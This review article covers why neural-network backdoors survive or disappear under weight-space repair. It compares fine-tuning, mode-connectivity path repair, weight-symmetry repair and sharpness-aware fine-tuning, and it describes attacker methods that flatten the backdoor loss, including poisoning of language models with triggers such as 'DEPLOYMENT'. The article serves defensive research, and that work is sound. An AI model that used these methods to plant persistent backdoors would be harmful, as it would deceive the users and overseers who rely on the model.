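# Flat loss basins and the survival of backdoors under weight-space repair

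## Backdoors, repair by changing weights, and flat minima

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a neural network during training. The network behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the network gives the output the attacker chose. A user who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it by changing the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some backdoors disappear after a short round of extra training on clean data, while others survive much harsher treatment almost intact. One geometric explanation is that a backdoor survives when it sits in a wide, flat region of the loss, and both attackers and defenders have built methods on this idea.

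*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration on road signs. Its backdoored network recognized clean American signs about as well as a network trained only on clean data, but it classified about 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them. The usual laboratory version is simpler. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny color photographs in ten classes. They pasted a square of 3×3 pixels into the bottom right corner of a tenth of the training images and changed the labels of those images to class 0, "airplane". A network trained on this mixture learns to classify ordinary images correctly and to classify any image with the square as an airplane.

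Language models can learn the same kind of rule. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, continued training an open model with 6.9 billion weights on text that switched from English to German after a trigger. The resulting model continued ordinary English text in English but switched to German when it saw the trigger. In a separate experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, produce gibberish.

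### Who holds what

In all of this work, the person using the model did not train it. Gu and colleagues describe a user who pays an outside company to train a network or downloads a finished one, and accepts it only if it is accurate enough on held-out test images. That check misses the backdoor because the test images contain no triggers. On handwritten digits, the error rate of their backdoored networks on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network trained without a backdoor.

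Pham and colleagues give the attacker full control over the trigger, the poisoned data and the training schedule. The user then receives the weights and has a small clean dataset, which in their experiments is 5% of the training images. Souly and colleagues assume a weaker attacker who can only slip documents into somebody else's training data. The difference matters because an attacker generally needs to control how the training runs, not only the data, to shape the loss around the model.

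Two losses describe the state of such a model. Write $\theta$ for the full list of weights, $f_\theta$ for the network, $T(x)$ for an input $x$ with the trigger added, and $y^*$ for the attacker's label. Then

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) = \text{average of } \ell(f_\theta(x),\, y), \qquad L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) = \text{average of } \ell(f_\theta(T(x)),\, y^*),$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is usually the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label in question. The first is the clean loss and the second the backdoor loss. A low backdoor loss is good news for the attacker. Conventional backdoor training pushes both down at once, by running an ordinary optimizer on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples.

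Each loss has a matching score that is easier to interpret. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the network gets right. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that get the attacker's output. Pham and colleagues exclude test images that actually show airplanes from the ASR, since those would count as successes even without a backdoor. For the German backdoor, clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free generations that stay in English, and ASR is the share of triggered generations that switch to German.

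Loss and ASR move together, but not exactly. A triggered input can escape the attacker's label only if the network gives that label a probability of at most one half, which makes the cross-entropy on that input at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. An average backdoor loss of 0.05 therefore means that at most 0.05/0.69, or about 7%, of triggered inputs escape. The backdoor loss can also rise considerably before ASR drops at all, since the attacker's label only has to remain more probable than any other label. The user does not know $T$ and can measure neither the backdoor loss nor ASR, so any repair has to work through the clean data and the weights.

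### Why clean fine-tuning can erase a backdoor

The obvious repair is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on the clean data. It is unclear why this should work, because no clean example contains the trigger, so none contradicts the rule "square means airplane". A network could fit all the clean data perfectly and still keep the rule.

The usual explanation for why fine-tuning can remove a backdoor is catastrophic forgetting. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) use the term for a network's abrupt loss of an earlier task when it goes on to train on a later one. This happens because training on the second task changes weights that the first depended on. They showed it with a series of digit-recognition tasks, each of which shuffled the pixels in a different fixed order. Under plain gradient descent, performance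 on the first task deteriorated once training moved to the second, and it got worse the longer training went on. Mixing the tasks prevents this because the optimizer then has to fit both throughout training. Conventional backdoor training mixes clean and poisoned data in the same way. Fine-tuning drops the poisoned data, so training no longer reinforces the backdoor.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also point out that large networks have many weight settings that perform equally well on a task, so a good solution to a new task probably exists close to the old one. Similarly, there are likely to be settings near a backdoored model that fit the clean data, some with the backdoor and some without it.

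The kind the repair reaches depends partly on how far it goes. In Pham and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, conventional training produced a network with 91.54% clean accuracy and an ASR of 99.64%. Fifty passes over the clean data at a learning rate of 0.01 cut ASR to 1.79% and clean accuracy to 88.68%. Halving the learning rate kept clean accuracy at 90.17% but left ASR at 14.08%.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found a case where plain fine-tuning mostly fails. Fine-tuning on 5% of the clean data reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of a corner-patch backdoor from 93.79% to 1.70%. When the trigger was a whole second image blended into the picture, ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. Most weights in the last convolutional layer had hardly changed. Their explanation is that the backdoored network already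 fitted the clean samples, so the gradients were too small to change the weights much. This is a different cause of survival from a flat backdoor loss, but the two are easy to confuse because either one leaves the backdoor working after fine-tuning.

There is less evidence on language models. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, note that researchers have rarely examined how later fine-tuning by users affects a backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued training their German-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and ASR declined slowly. Every version started with an ASR near 100%, but the rate of decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the earlier training. One version's ASR fell faster than another's at first but ended up higher, so a single number may not be enough to measure persistence.

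### The loss as a surface

A network with $d$ weights is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and a loss function assigns each point a height. With two weights, this gives a landscape of hills and valleys. The same terms apply to a network with eleven million weights, although its landscape can't be drawn. Training moves the point downhill, and a repair moves it again, starting from where the attacker stopped. The repair's displacement is the straight-line distance between its start and end points, $\|\theta_{\text{repaired}} - \theta_{\text{backdoored}}\|$.

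The clean loss and the backdoor loss define two landscapes over the same weight space. The attacker supplies weights where both losses are low, but the user wants weights where the clean loss is low and the backdoor loss is high.

A basin is a connected region in which a given loss stays below some level. To visualize one, researchers pick a direction $\delta$ in weight space and plot the loss at $\theta + \alpha\delta$ as $\alpha$ grows, or draw a contour map over two directions. The result depends heavily on the direction chosen. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) plotted failure rates on standard benchmarks, rather than a smooth loss, around three language models with seven to eight billion weights. They were studying how models lose ordinary abilities and did not consider backdoors.

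Along random directions, the models performed almost identically up to a certain distance and then collapsed. Along the worst direction an optimizer could find, every ability collapsed by the smallest distance plotted. Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. The direction from one model to its developer's own later version behaved much like a random one. Fine-tuning on a more distant dataset gave a narrower basin, and ten steps on harmful examples gave a direction along which the model's safety behavior broke down quickly while its mathematics and coding held up. A basin's width therefore depends on the direction, and the width that matters for a repair is the one along the path the repair takes.

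Linear interpolation looks at exactly that path, or at least at its straight-line version. Take the backdoored weights $\theta_B$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_F$, and form the blends

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_B + t\,\theta_F, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Each blend averages the two networks' weights, not their outputs, to give a single network with its own clean and backdoor losses. For conventionally trained backdoors, Pham and colleagues found that the clean loss stayed level from $\theta_B$ to $\theta_F$, while the backdoor loss rose gradually and ASR fell almost to zero. The two models share a basin of the clean loss, but only $\theta_B$ lies in the basin of the backdoor loss. A straight line between models can also cross a ridge of high loss that a curved path would avoid, and one family of repairs looks for a clean model along such curves.

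### Measuring sharpness

Sharpness is how fast a loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum, and flatness is its opposite. The standard way to put a number on it starts from the second-order approximation of the loss near a point:

$$L(\theta+\delta) \approx L(\theta) + \delta^\top \nabla L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives $H_{ij} = \partial^2 L / \partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for small steps any rise in the loss comes from the curvature term.

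The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the steepest direction. It gives a ceiling on the damage that a step can do within this approximation:

$$L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\delta\|^2 .$$

Pham and colleagues apply this inequality to the loss on their mixture of clean and poisoned training data to argue that their backdoors should survive. The trace of the Hessian, $\operatorname{tr} H = \sum_i H_{ii}$, is the sum of the curvatures along the $d$ coordinate directions. Dividing it by $d$ gives the average curvature, so a step of length $r$ in a random direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2} r^2\, \operatorname{tr} H / d$.

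The two numbers can differ greatly. Suppose a model has 100 weights, with curvature 10 in one direction and zero in the other 99. A step of length 1 raises the loss by 5 in the steep direction, but by only 0.05 on average in a random direction. Either number is hard to interpret without knowing which loss it was computed from, since a point can be flat for the clean loss and sharp for the backdoor loss. Rescaling a network's weights can also change both numbers without changing what the network computes.

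Fisher information approaches sensitivity from the side of the outputs. For a single weight it is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}\right],$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to output $y$ on input $x$, and the average runs over inputs and over outputs drawn from the model's own predictions. A large $F_i$ means that a small change in weight $i$ shifts those predictions a lot. Take a yes-or-no model with one weight, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$. Its Fisher information at $x=1$ works out to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. A very confident model is hard to budge with a small push.

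Kirkpatrick and colleagues list three properties that make the Fisher information popular: near a minimum it matches the second derivative of the loss, it can be computed from first derivatives alone, and it is never negative. To reduce forgetting of a first task while the network learned a second, they added a penalty proportional to $\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$, which holds weights closer to their old values the more they mattered for the first task. An attacker can treat a backdoor as the first task and use the same penalty to preserve it.

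### Sharpness-aware minimization

Measuring flatness after the fact is one thing, and training for it is another. The standard tool is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced to make ordinary networks more accurate on new data. Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ with a low loss. SAM looks for weights whose whole neighborhood has a low loss:

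$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho}\; L(w+\epsilon).$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss within distance $\rho$ of $w$. Foret and colleagues define sharpness as the gap between this maximum and the loss at $w$, so the objective adds the sharpness to the loss at $w$.

Finding the true worst point at every training step would cost far too much. SAM replaces the search with two gradient computations:

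1. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla L(w)$ and step uphill by the full radius, $\hat\epsilon = \rho\, g/\|g\|$.
2. Compute the gradient again at the shifted point $w + \hat\epsilon$, go back to $w$, and take the ordinary downhill step with this second gradient: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w+\hat\epsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The first step treats the loss as linear within the radius. The second ignores how $\hat\epsilon$ changes with $w$, which drops some second-derivative terms. In an initial experiment, Foret and colleagues restored those terms and, to their surprise, got worse results. The method roughly doubles the computation per training step.

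An example with one weight shows how SAM works. Let $L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4\,w^2$, which has curvature 4 and its minimum at zero, and start from $w = 1$ with radius $\rho = 0.1$ and learning rate $\eta = 0.1$. The gradient is 4, so the uphill step goes to 1.1, where the gradient is 4.4. SAM applies that gradient at the starting point and moves to $1 - 0.1 \times 4.4 = 0.56$, while plain gradient descent would move to 0.60. The extra 0.4 in the gradient is the curvature times the radius, so it grows with the curvature.

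This valley has only one minimum, and both methods move toward it. The preference for flatness appears only when there is more than one minimum. If a second valley, equally deep but with curvature 0.4, lay next to the first, the ordinary loss would be zero at the bottom of each, so ordinary training would not favor either. The SAM objective would be $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$ at the bottom of the steep valley and 0.002 at the bottom of the gentle one, so SAM would favor the gentle valley.

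SAM can flatten the loss of real networks substantially. Foret and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and estimated that the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. They used clean data, but SAM flattens the loss on whatever data it is run on, so an attacker can use it on a mixture that includes triggered images, and a defender can use it on clean images alone.

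### The hypothesis

In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) apply the geometric picture to language models, with triggers such as the word "DEPLOYMENT" and attacker-chosen outputs such as the refusal "I cannot help". They treat a user's fine-tuning as a drift of the weights away from the backdoored model and map the backdoor loss along two perpendicular directions around that model. They report that conventional poisoning often leaves the model in a narrow, sharp basin of the backdoor loss, so even a modest drift carries it out. Pham and colleagues reason the same way about image classifiers. Both attacks rest on the hypothesis that if the backdoor loss stays low all around the model, a repair that moves the weights a little will not remove the backdoor.

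Suppose $L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_B + \delta)$ stays low enough for the backdoor to work for every $\delta$ of length up to $r$. Then a repair must move the weights by more than $r$ to succeed. Under the quadratic approximation, if the backdoor keeps working until its loss has risen by $\Delta$, this radius is $r = \sqrt{2\Delta/\lambda_{\max}}$, with $\lambda_{\max}$ now taken from the Hessian of the backdoor loss. For $\Delta = 0.1$, an attacker who reduces the curvature from 24 to 1 increases the radius about fivefold, from about 0.09 to about 0.45.

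## Mode connectivity repair: finding a clean model on a path between backdoored ones

Any repair that moves the weights a long way risks ruining the model, since most long moves raise the clean loss along with the backdoor loss. Mode connectivity suggests a way to move the weights far while keeping the clean loss low. Several groups reported in 2018 that a simple curve of low loss often joins two networks from separate training runs, even when the straight line between them crosses a region of high loss. Zhao, Chen and colleagues used such curves to repair backdoored image classifiers in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020). In their main setting, the user has two backdoored models and a small set of clean images, and looks for a clean model on a curve between the two models.

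### Building the path

Call the two backdoored models $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The path is a quadratic Bezier curve, which needs one further point $c$ to set its bend:

$$\phi_c(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,c + t^2\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The control point $c$ is itself a full list of weights, as long as $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$. The user holds the two ends fixed and chooses $c$ to make the clean loss, averaged along the curve, as low as possible:

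$$\min_{c}\;\int_0^1 L_{\text{clean}}\big(\phi_c(t)\big)\,dt .$$

Each training step draws a random $t$, forms the single network $\phi_c(t)$, computes its loss on some clean images and adjusts $c$. The gradient for $c$ is $2t(1-t)$ times the gradient at the sampled network, so values of $t$ near $1/2$ move $c$ the most and values near 0 or 1 barely move it.

After training, the user picks one value of $t$ and keeps the corresponding network. At $t = 0.1$ its weights are $0.81\,\theta_1 + 0.18\,c + 0.01\,\theta_2$. The repaired model is therefore mostly the first backdoored model, and the second affects it almost entirely through its influence on $c$ during training.

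This training uses no triggered images, so it keeps clean accuracy high along the curve without keeping the backdoor loss low between the ends. The same is true of fine-tuning, but fine-tuning starts from a model that already fits the clean data, which was Zhu and colleagues' explanation for why the weights sometimes hardly move. Path training starts from blends of two separately trained networks, which usually fit the clean data badly, so it has large errors to correct. This is probably part of why the method works, though Zhao and colleagues did not test it. They compared how the loss responds to small changes in the input image and found that networks on the path resembled the two ends more closely on clean images than on triggered ones, which describes the repair more than it explains it.

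### Results on two image datasets

Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of backdoored networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits. They put a white block in the bottom right of 10% of the training images, relabeled those images as class 1, and trained both networks in a pair on the same poisoned data. Before repair, the two CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 15% and 13% of clean images, and each classified at least 98% of triggered images as class 1.

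The backdoor disappeared a short distance from either end of the path, and most networks between $t = 0.1$ and $t = 0.9$ resisted the trigger. Clean accuracy was usually worst near the middle, so a user does best with a point near one end. The table compares such points with the alternatives, using 2,500 clean images on CIFAR-10 ($t = 0.1$) and 250 on SVHN ($t = 0.2$).

| Repair | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | SVHN clean accuracy | SVHN ASR |
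|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 88% | 1.1% | 89% | 4.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 84% | 1.5% | 89% | 63% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 88% | 43% | 91% | 92% |
| New network from clean images only | 50% | 0.4% | 34% | 2.2% |
| Random noise on the first model | 21% | 97% | 13% | 51% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removed the backdoor about as well as the path did but reduced clean accuracy by four more points. On SVHN, the two methods were equally accurate, but fine-tuning left most of the backdoor in place. Pruning, which here means deleting the filters that contribute least to the output, preserved clean accuracy but also left much of the backdoor in place.

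Fine-tuning sometimes gave better clean accuracy than the path. With a different network design on CIFAR-10 and 250 clean images, it reached 83% clean accuracy against 77% for the path, although its ASR was 20% against 2.3%. Fine-tuning also depends heavily on its learning rate. With 1,000 images, a low rate gave better clean accuracy than the path but left ASR at about 40%. A user who cannot measure ASR has no direct way to notice that the backdoor still works.

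The same difficulty applies to choosing $t$, which was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.7 in the reported comparisons. Zhao and colleagues suggest moving along the path until clean accuracy has fallen by about 6 percentage points, or 10 if the user has to estimate accuracy from the repair images. They based these thresholds on the attacks they tried, and the thresholds would fail against a backdoor that survives farther along the path.

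The low ASR reflects a real recovery rather than a switch from the attacker's label to another wrong one. Away from the ends of the path, the networks' error on triggered images, measured against the correct labels, followed a similar trend to their error on clean images. The result was also stable across ten runs with different starting points and learning rates, with average ASR using 2,500 images staying between 0.8% and 1.2% at the points reported.

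### Starting from one backdoored model

Someone who downloads a model usually has only one copy. In this case, Zhao and colleagues fine-tune the model on clean data, then train a path between the original and the fine-tuned copy. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on 2,000 images for 100 passes and trained paths with various amounts of clean data. With 250 images for the path, the network at $t = 0.25$ no longer assigned the attacker's label to any triggered image.

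However, the fine-tuned copy in this experiment no longer responded to the trigger either, and it was more accurate on clean images than the network at $t = 0.25$, so the user could have kept it instead. The experiment shows that the backdoor disappears early on the way to a clean model, but it doesn't show that a path can succeed where fine-tuning fails. Showing that would require a fine-tuned copy that still had the backdoor, and then both ends of the path might lie in the same basin of the backdoor loss.

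### What random noise did to the backdoor

In the last row of the table, noise cut the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy to 21%, yet 97% of triggered images still got the attacker's label, which looks like evidence of a robust backdoor. Zhao and colleagues drew the noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the absolute difference between the two backdoored models. If they did this weight by weight, the noise typically moved the network as far as the whole distance between the two models, but in a random direction.

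Another reading is that the network has collapsed and predicts class 1 for every image. Such a network would have a clean accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 and an ASR of 100%, even though it ignores the trigger. The poisoned training data would favor this collapse, because relabeling a tenth of the images as class 1 raises that class's share from 10% to about 19%.

A clean accuracy of 21% does not rule this out. Class 1 accounts for at most 10 of those 21 points, so at least 11% of clean images must have received another label, and up to 89% could have received class 1 without any trigger. In that case, an ASR of 97% would be only 8 points above the rate without the trigger. On the second CIFAR-10 network design, the results are even closer to a full collapse, with clean accuracies of 12% and 10% and ASRs of 95% and 97%.

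The missing measurement is the share of *untriggered* images from other classes that the noisy network assigns to class 1. If that share were 15%, the trigger would still account for most of the ASR, whereas at 88% the ASR would mostly reflect a damaged classifier that assigns images to class 1 with or without the trigger. Testing with less noise would also help, since a backdoor that outlasts clean accuracy should produce a high ASR and a low rate of false class-1 answers while the network is only partly damaged.

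In the noise test, Zhao and colleagues generated 1,000 noisy versions of a backdoored model and found that they had low clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. This supports their narrower conclusion that a user is unlikely to find a good repair by chance.

### An attacker who knows about the path

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects this repair. The attacker trains two backdoored models, connects them with a curve trained on poisoned data, and updates the two models during that training. At every point on the resulting curve, the backdoor fails on fewer than 5% of triggered images. The attacker then releases only the two updated models.

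The user's path still removed the backdoor. With 2,500 clean images, the network at $t = 0.27$ had 90% clean accuracy and an ASR of 3.8%. This is probably because the attacker chooses the endpoints but not the control point. Many curves of low clean loss can join the same two models, and nothing steers the user's training toward the attacker's curve.

The attack narrowed the safe part of the path to roughly $t = 0.25$ to $0.75$, which excludes the earlier choice of $t = 0.1$. It was also a fairly mild test, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same 2,500 images reduced ASR to 4.1%. The attacker had lowered the backdoor loss along one curve, which is a much weaker property than low loss in every direction around each model.

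### Weaker results on other triggers

The repair performed worse when later work tested it on a wider range of backdoors. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) compared it with the paper's own method, which fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network and then trains the original to match the copy's internal patterns of activity. Both methods used 5% of the clean training data. Across six attacks, path repair at $t = 0.3$ left an average ASR of 25.59%, compared with 7.22% for distillation and 37.36% for plain fine-tuning.

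Attack success after path repair varied widely around the average. It was 4.65% for a simple patch trigger, 41.25% for a trigger optimized against the network, and 64.33% for one blended into the whole image. Plain fine-tuning did better on the blended trigger, at 36.60%. Li and colleagues suggest that complicated noise in a trigger hinders the training of the path. Path training uses no triggered images, so any such effect would have to come through the weights of the backdoored models at the ends. With more clean data, equal to 20% of the training set, both path repair and distillation stopped nearly all of the attacks.

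In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) designed a backdoor with no fixed trigger. A second network generates a different pattern for each image, and a pattern made for one image is not supposed to work on another. On CIFAR-10, the attack had an ASR of 99.32%. When they connected two backdoored models, the share of triggered images that escaped the attack stayed close to the error rate on clean images all along the path. The largest gap was 20 percentage points, at the midpoint with 2,500 clean images. No model on the path was both accurate and free of the backdoor.

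Backdoors in other kinds of vision model may also be hard to repair. In *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022) attacked networks that follow an object through a video. Their trigger makes the tracker lose the object, so they measured tracking precision instead of ASR. For one tracker, precision was 84.01% on ordinary videos and 25.52% when the trigger appeared only in the first frame. They tested several defenses, including model repair, and concluded that the attack resists them. After fine-tuning, precision was still more than 40 points lower on triggered videos than on ordinary ones.

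None of these attacks was designed to flatten the backdoor loss, so a backdoor can evidently survive path repair for other reasons, such as the form of its trigger.

### Using weight symmetry to reach a different basin

In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trace many of these failures to the models at the ends of the path. They connected a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, whose nearly invisible trigger varies from image to image, to a slightly fine-tuned copy of itself. The two models lay in the same basin, and the backdoor loss stayed low along the whole curve. In their wider tests, this repair reduced the same attack's ASR only from 94.91% to 92.06%.

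The solution uses the fact that the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. For example, suppose a network with two hidden neurons computes $f(x) = 2\,\sigma(3x) + 5\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Swapping the neurons gives $5\,\sigma(x) + 2\,\sigma(3x)$, which is the same function with its weights in different positions. Both versions output 11 at $x = 1$, but averaging their weights position by position gives $3.5\,\sigma(2x) + 3.5\,\sigma(2x)$, which outputs 14. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore be far apart in weight space, and the networks between them can compute quite different functions.

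The repair, which Peng and colleagues call Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity, works as follows:

1. Copy the backdoored network and reorder the copy's neurons so that their activity on clean images matches the original's as badly as possible. The copy computes the same function and is just as backdoored.
2. Train a Bezier curve between the original and the copy on clean data, and take the network at $t = 0.4$. Its backdoor loss is high, but its clean loss has risen too.
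3. Reorder that network's neurons to match the original as well as possible. Train a second curve between the two, and again take $t = 0.4$. This recovers most of the clean accuracy.
4. Fine-tune slightly and repeat. Peng and colleagues use three rounds for ordinary classifiers.

Each curve takes 200 passes over the clean data, so the full procedure takes 1,200 passes, compared with 100 for the path in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

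Peng and colleagues also give a theorem comparing two curves that start from the same model. If the far ends have weights of equal size in each layer and the curves bend by equal amounts, the upper bound on the average loss is higher for the curve whose far end has the more mismatched neurons. This fits the design, but it does not prove that the backdoor will disappear, because a higher bound allows a higher loss without forcing one. The same argument also raises the bound on the clean loss. The two losses separate because the user trains the curve on clean images only.

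The measured results are much stronger than the theorem. With 5% of the clean training data, the method brought ASR below 15% for every attack tested on three image datasets. The hardest case on CIFAR-10 was a blended trigger in 1% of the training images. The method reduced its ASR from 94.88% to 12.46%, while ordinary path repair left it at 93.10%. For the input-aware attack with 5% of the data poisoned, ASR fell from 90.20% to 5.07%.

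The method also works without labels, because the curve can use the model's original training loss. On a backdoored version of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the method reduced ASR on one test dataset from 99.86% to 0.88%, while ordinary path repair left it at 99.85%.

This lowers clean accuracy, usually by two to five points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet100, a harder task with 100 classes, the clean accuracy of one blended-trigger model dropped from 84.90% to 75.88%, whereas ordinary path repair left accuracy unchanged and the backdoor intact.

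Peng and colleagues then attacked their own repair method. Their attacker makes a reordered copy of the model, trains a backdoored curve between the copy and the original while updating both endpoint models, and releases one of them. Across eight attacks adapted this way, ASR after repair was at most 7.26% on CIFAR-10 and 9.61% on ImageNet100. As with the earlier path-aware attack, the user trains a new curve on clean data. Many reorderings also satisfy the mismatch criterion, so the user's copy can land in a different basin from the attacker's.

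### Flat backdoors on the path

Peng and colleagues included two attacks designed to produce a flatter loss. One is sequential backdoor learning (SBL), a two-stage method from Pham and colleagues that first trains the backdoor into the model, then continues training on clean data while limiting forgetting. The other is SAPA, a sharpness-aware data-poisoning attack from 2024. The table shows ASR on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned. "Path repair" here connects the model to its fine-tuned copy.

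| Backdoor | Before repair | Path repair | Weight-symmetry repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, conventional training | 88.74% | 7.62% | 1.90% |
| Patch, SBL | 93.48% | 91.82% | 1.12% |
| Blended, conventional training | 99.61% | 99.01% | 10.53% |
| Blended, SBL | 97.67% | 99.61% | 8.94% |
| SAPA | 100% | 100% | 4.51% |

The two patch rows are the best evidence here that the training method matters. Path repair nearly removed the conventional backdoor but barely weakened the SBL one. The blended rows show no contrast, because the conventional backdoor also survived.

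Even for patches, the contrast depends on the setting. With the same 5% poisoning, path repair left the conventional patch backdoor with an ASR of 55.21% on one alternative network design and 70.16% on another. On ImageNet100, the ASR stayed above 99%. A high ASR after path repair is therefore weak evidence of a flat backdoor unless path repair removes a conventional backdoor under the same conditions. SBL also changes the order of training as well as flatness.

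The last column counts against the idea that flatness protects a backdoor against repair in general. Reordering neurons preserves distances, so the backdoor basin around the copy is as wide as the one around the original. Widening both basins need not close the gap between them, and a curve trained on clean data can still pass through regions where the backdoor fails. At $t = 0.4$ the original contributes only 36% of the blend, compared with 81% at $t = 0.1$. The result is compatible with the hypothesis that a flat backdoor survives *small* displacements, but it limits how much flatness can protect a backdoor.

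These tests cover SBL and SAPA on image classifiers. The adaptive attacks used neither, so the results don't show what would happen if an attacker both flattened the backdoor loss around the model and prepared the path to its reordered copies. The results also give no direct evidence about flatness-trained watermarks or the language-model backdoors in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*.

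## Flatness as a cure: sharpness-aware and Fisher-guided repair

Attackers who want a durable backdoor look for a flat region of the backdoor loss. Some defenders also look for flat regions, but to remove backdoors. They report that ordinary backdoored models sit at unusually sharp points of the loss, and that the backdoor disappears when further training moves the model somewhere flatter. Both ideas can be true because they concern different losses. The defenders' repairs work well against most conventional backdoors, but it is less clear that flatness is the reason.

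### The neurons that plain fine-tuning misses

Zhu and colleagues examined the blended-image backdoor that kept an ASR of 82.22% after plain fine-tuning. They scored each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer by how much its activity changed when they added the trigger to an image. A high score marks a neuron that the backdoor relies on. During fine-tuning, the gradients were no larger for the high-scoring neurons than for the others, so the clean data did not push the backdoor neurons to change more than the rest.

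High-scoring neurons tended to have large weight norms (the square root of the sum of a neuron's squared weights). Zhu and colleagues suggest that large weights let the trigger's features override the image's ordinary features. Anyone who has the model can compute these norms without knowing the trigger, so the user can target large norms when repairing the model.

Their repair, FT-SAM, fine-tunes the model on clean data with a version of SAM that perturbs large weights more:

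$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\| \le \rho} L_{\text{clean}}(w+\epsilon), \qquad T_w = \operatorname{diag}(|w_1|, \dots, |w_d|).$$

FT-SAM divides each component of the perturbation by the size of its weight before it applies the limit $\rho$, so a large weight can move farther than a small one. If $g$ is the gradient of the clean loss, the uphill step becomes

$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{T_w^2\, g}{\|T_w\, g\|}.$$

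If two weights are 2 and 0.5, each with a gradient of 1, and the radius is 0.1, ordinary SAM shifts both by 0.07. The adaptive version shifts the large weight by 0.19 and the small one by 0.012, a ratio of sixteen to one. The rest of the training step is the same.

The formula gives large weights larger perturbations, but it doesn't guarantee that those weights will shrink. To first order, the adaptive objective adds $\rho\,\|T_w\, g\|$ to the clean loss, and the optimizer can lower that term by reducing the gradients or the weights. In measurements, however, FT-SAM noticeably reduced the neurons' norms and changed the neurons with the largest norms the most, while plain fine-tuning barely changed any of them.

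The table gives averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on each of the other datasets, with clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of everyday images, and GTSRB has 43 classes of German traffic signs.

| Dataset | ASR before | ASR, plain fine-tuning | ASR, FT-SAM | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.71% | 38.81% | 2.47% | 91.24% | 92.10% |
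| Tiny ImageNet | 89.64% | 41.76% | 1.16% | 56.35% | 52.18% |
| GTSRB | 97.71% | 62.43% | 0.57% | 97.35% | 97.02% |

FT-SAM cut the ASR of the blended backdoor to 4.91%. With only 500 clean images, it still lowered the ASR to 3.01%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.44% to 90.83%.

Zhu and colleagues also tested SAM without the adaptive scaling on CIFAR-10. It left an average ASR of 4.19%, so SAM itself provides most of the improvement over plain fine-tuning. The scaling mattered more for some attacks, such as one that optimizes its trigger against the network, where it lowered ASR from 14.02% to 4.12%.

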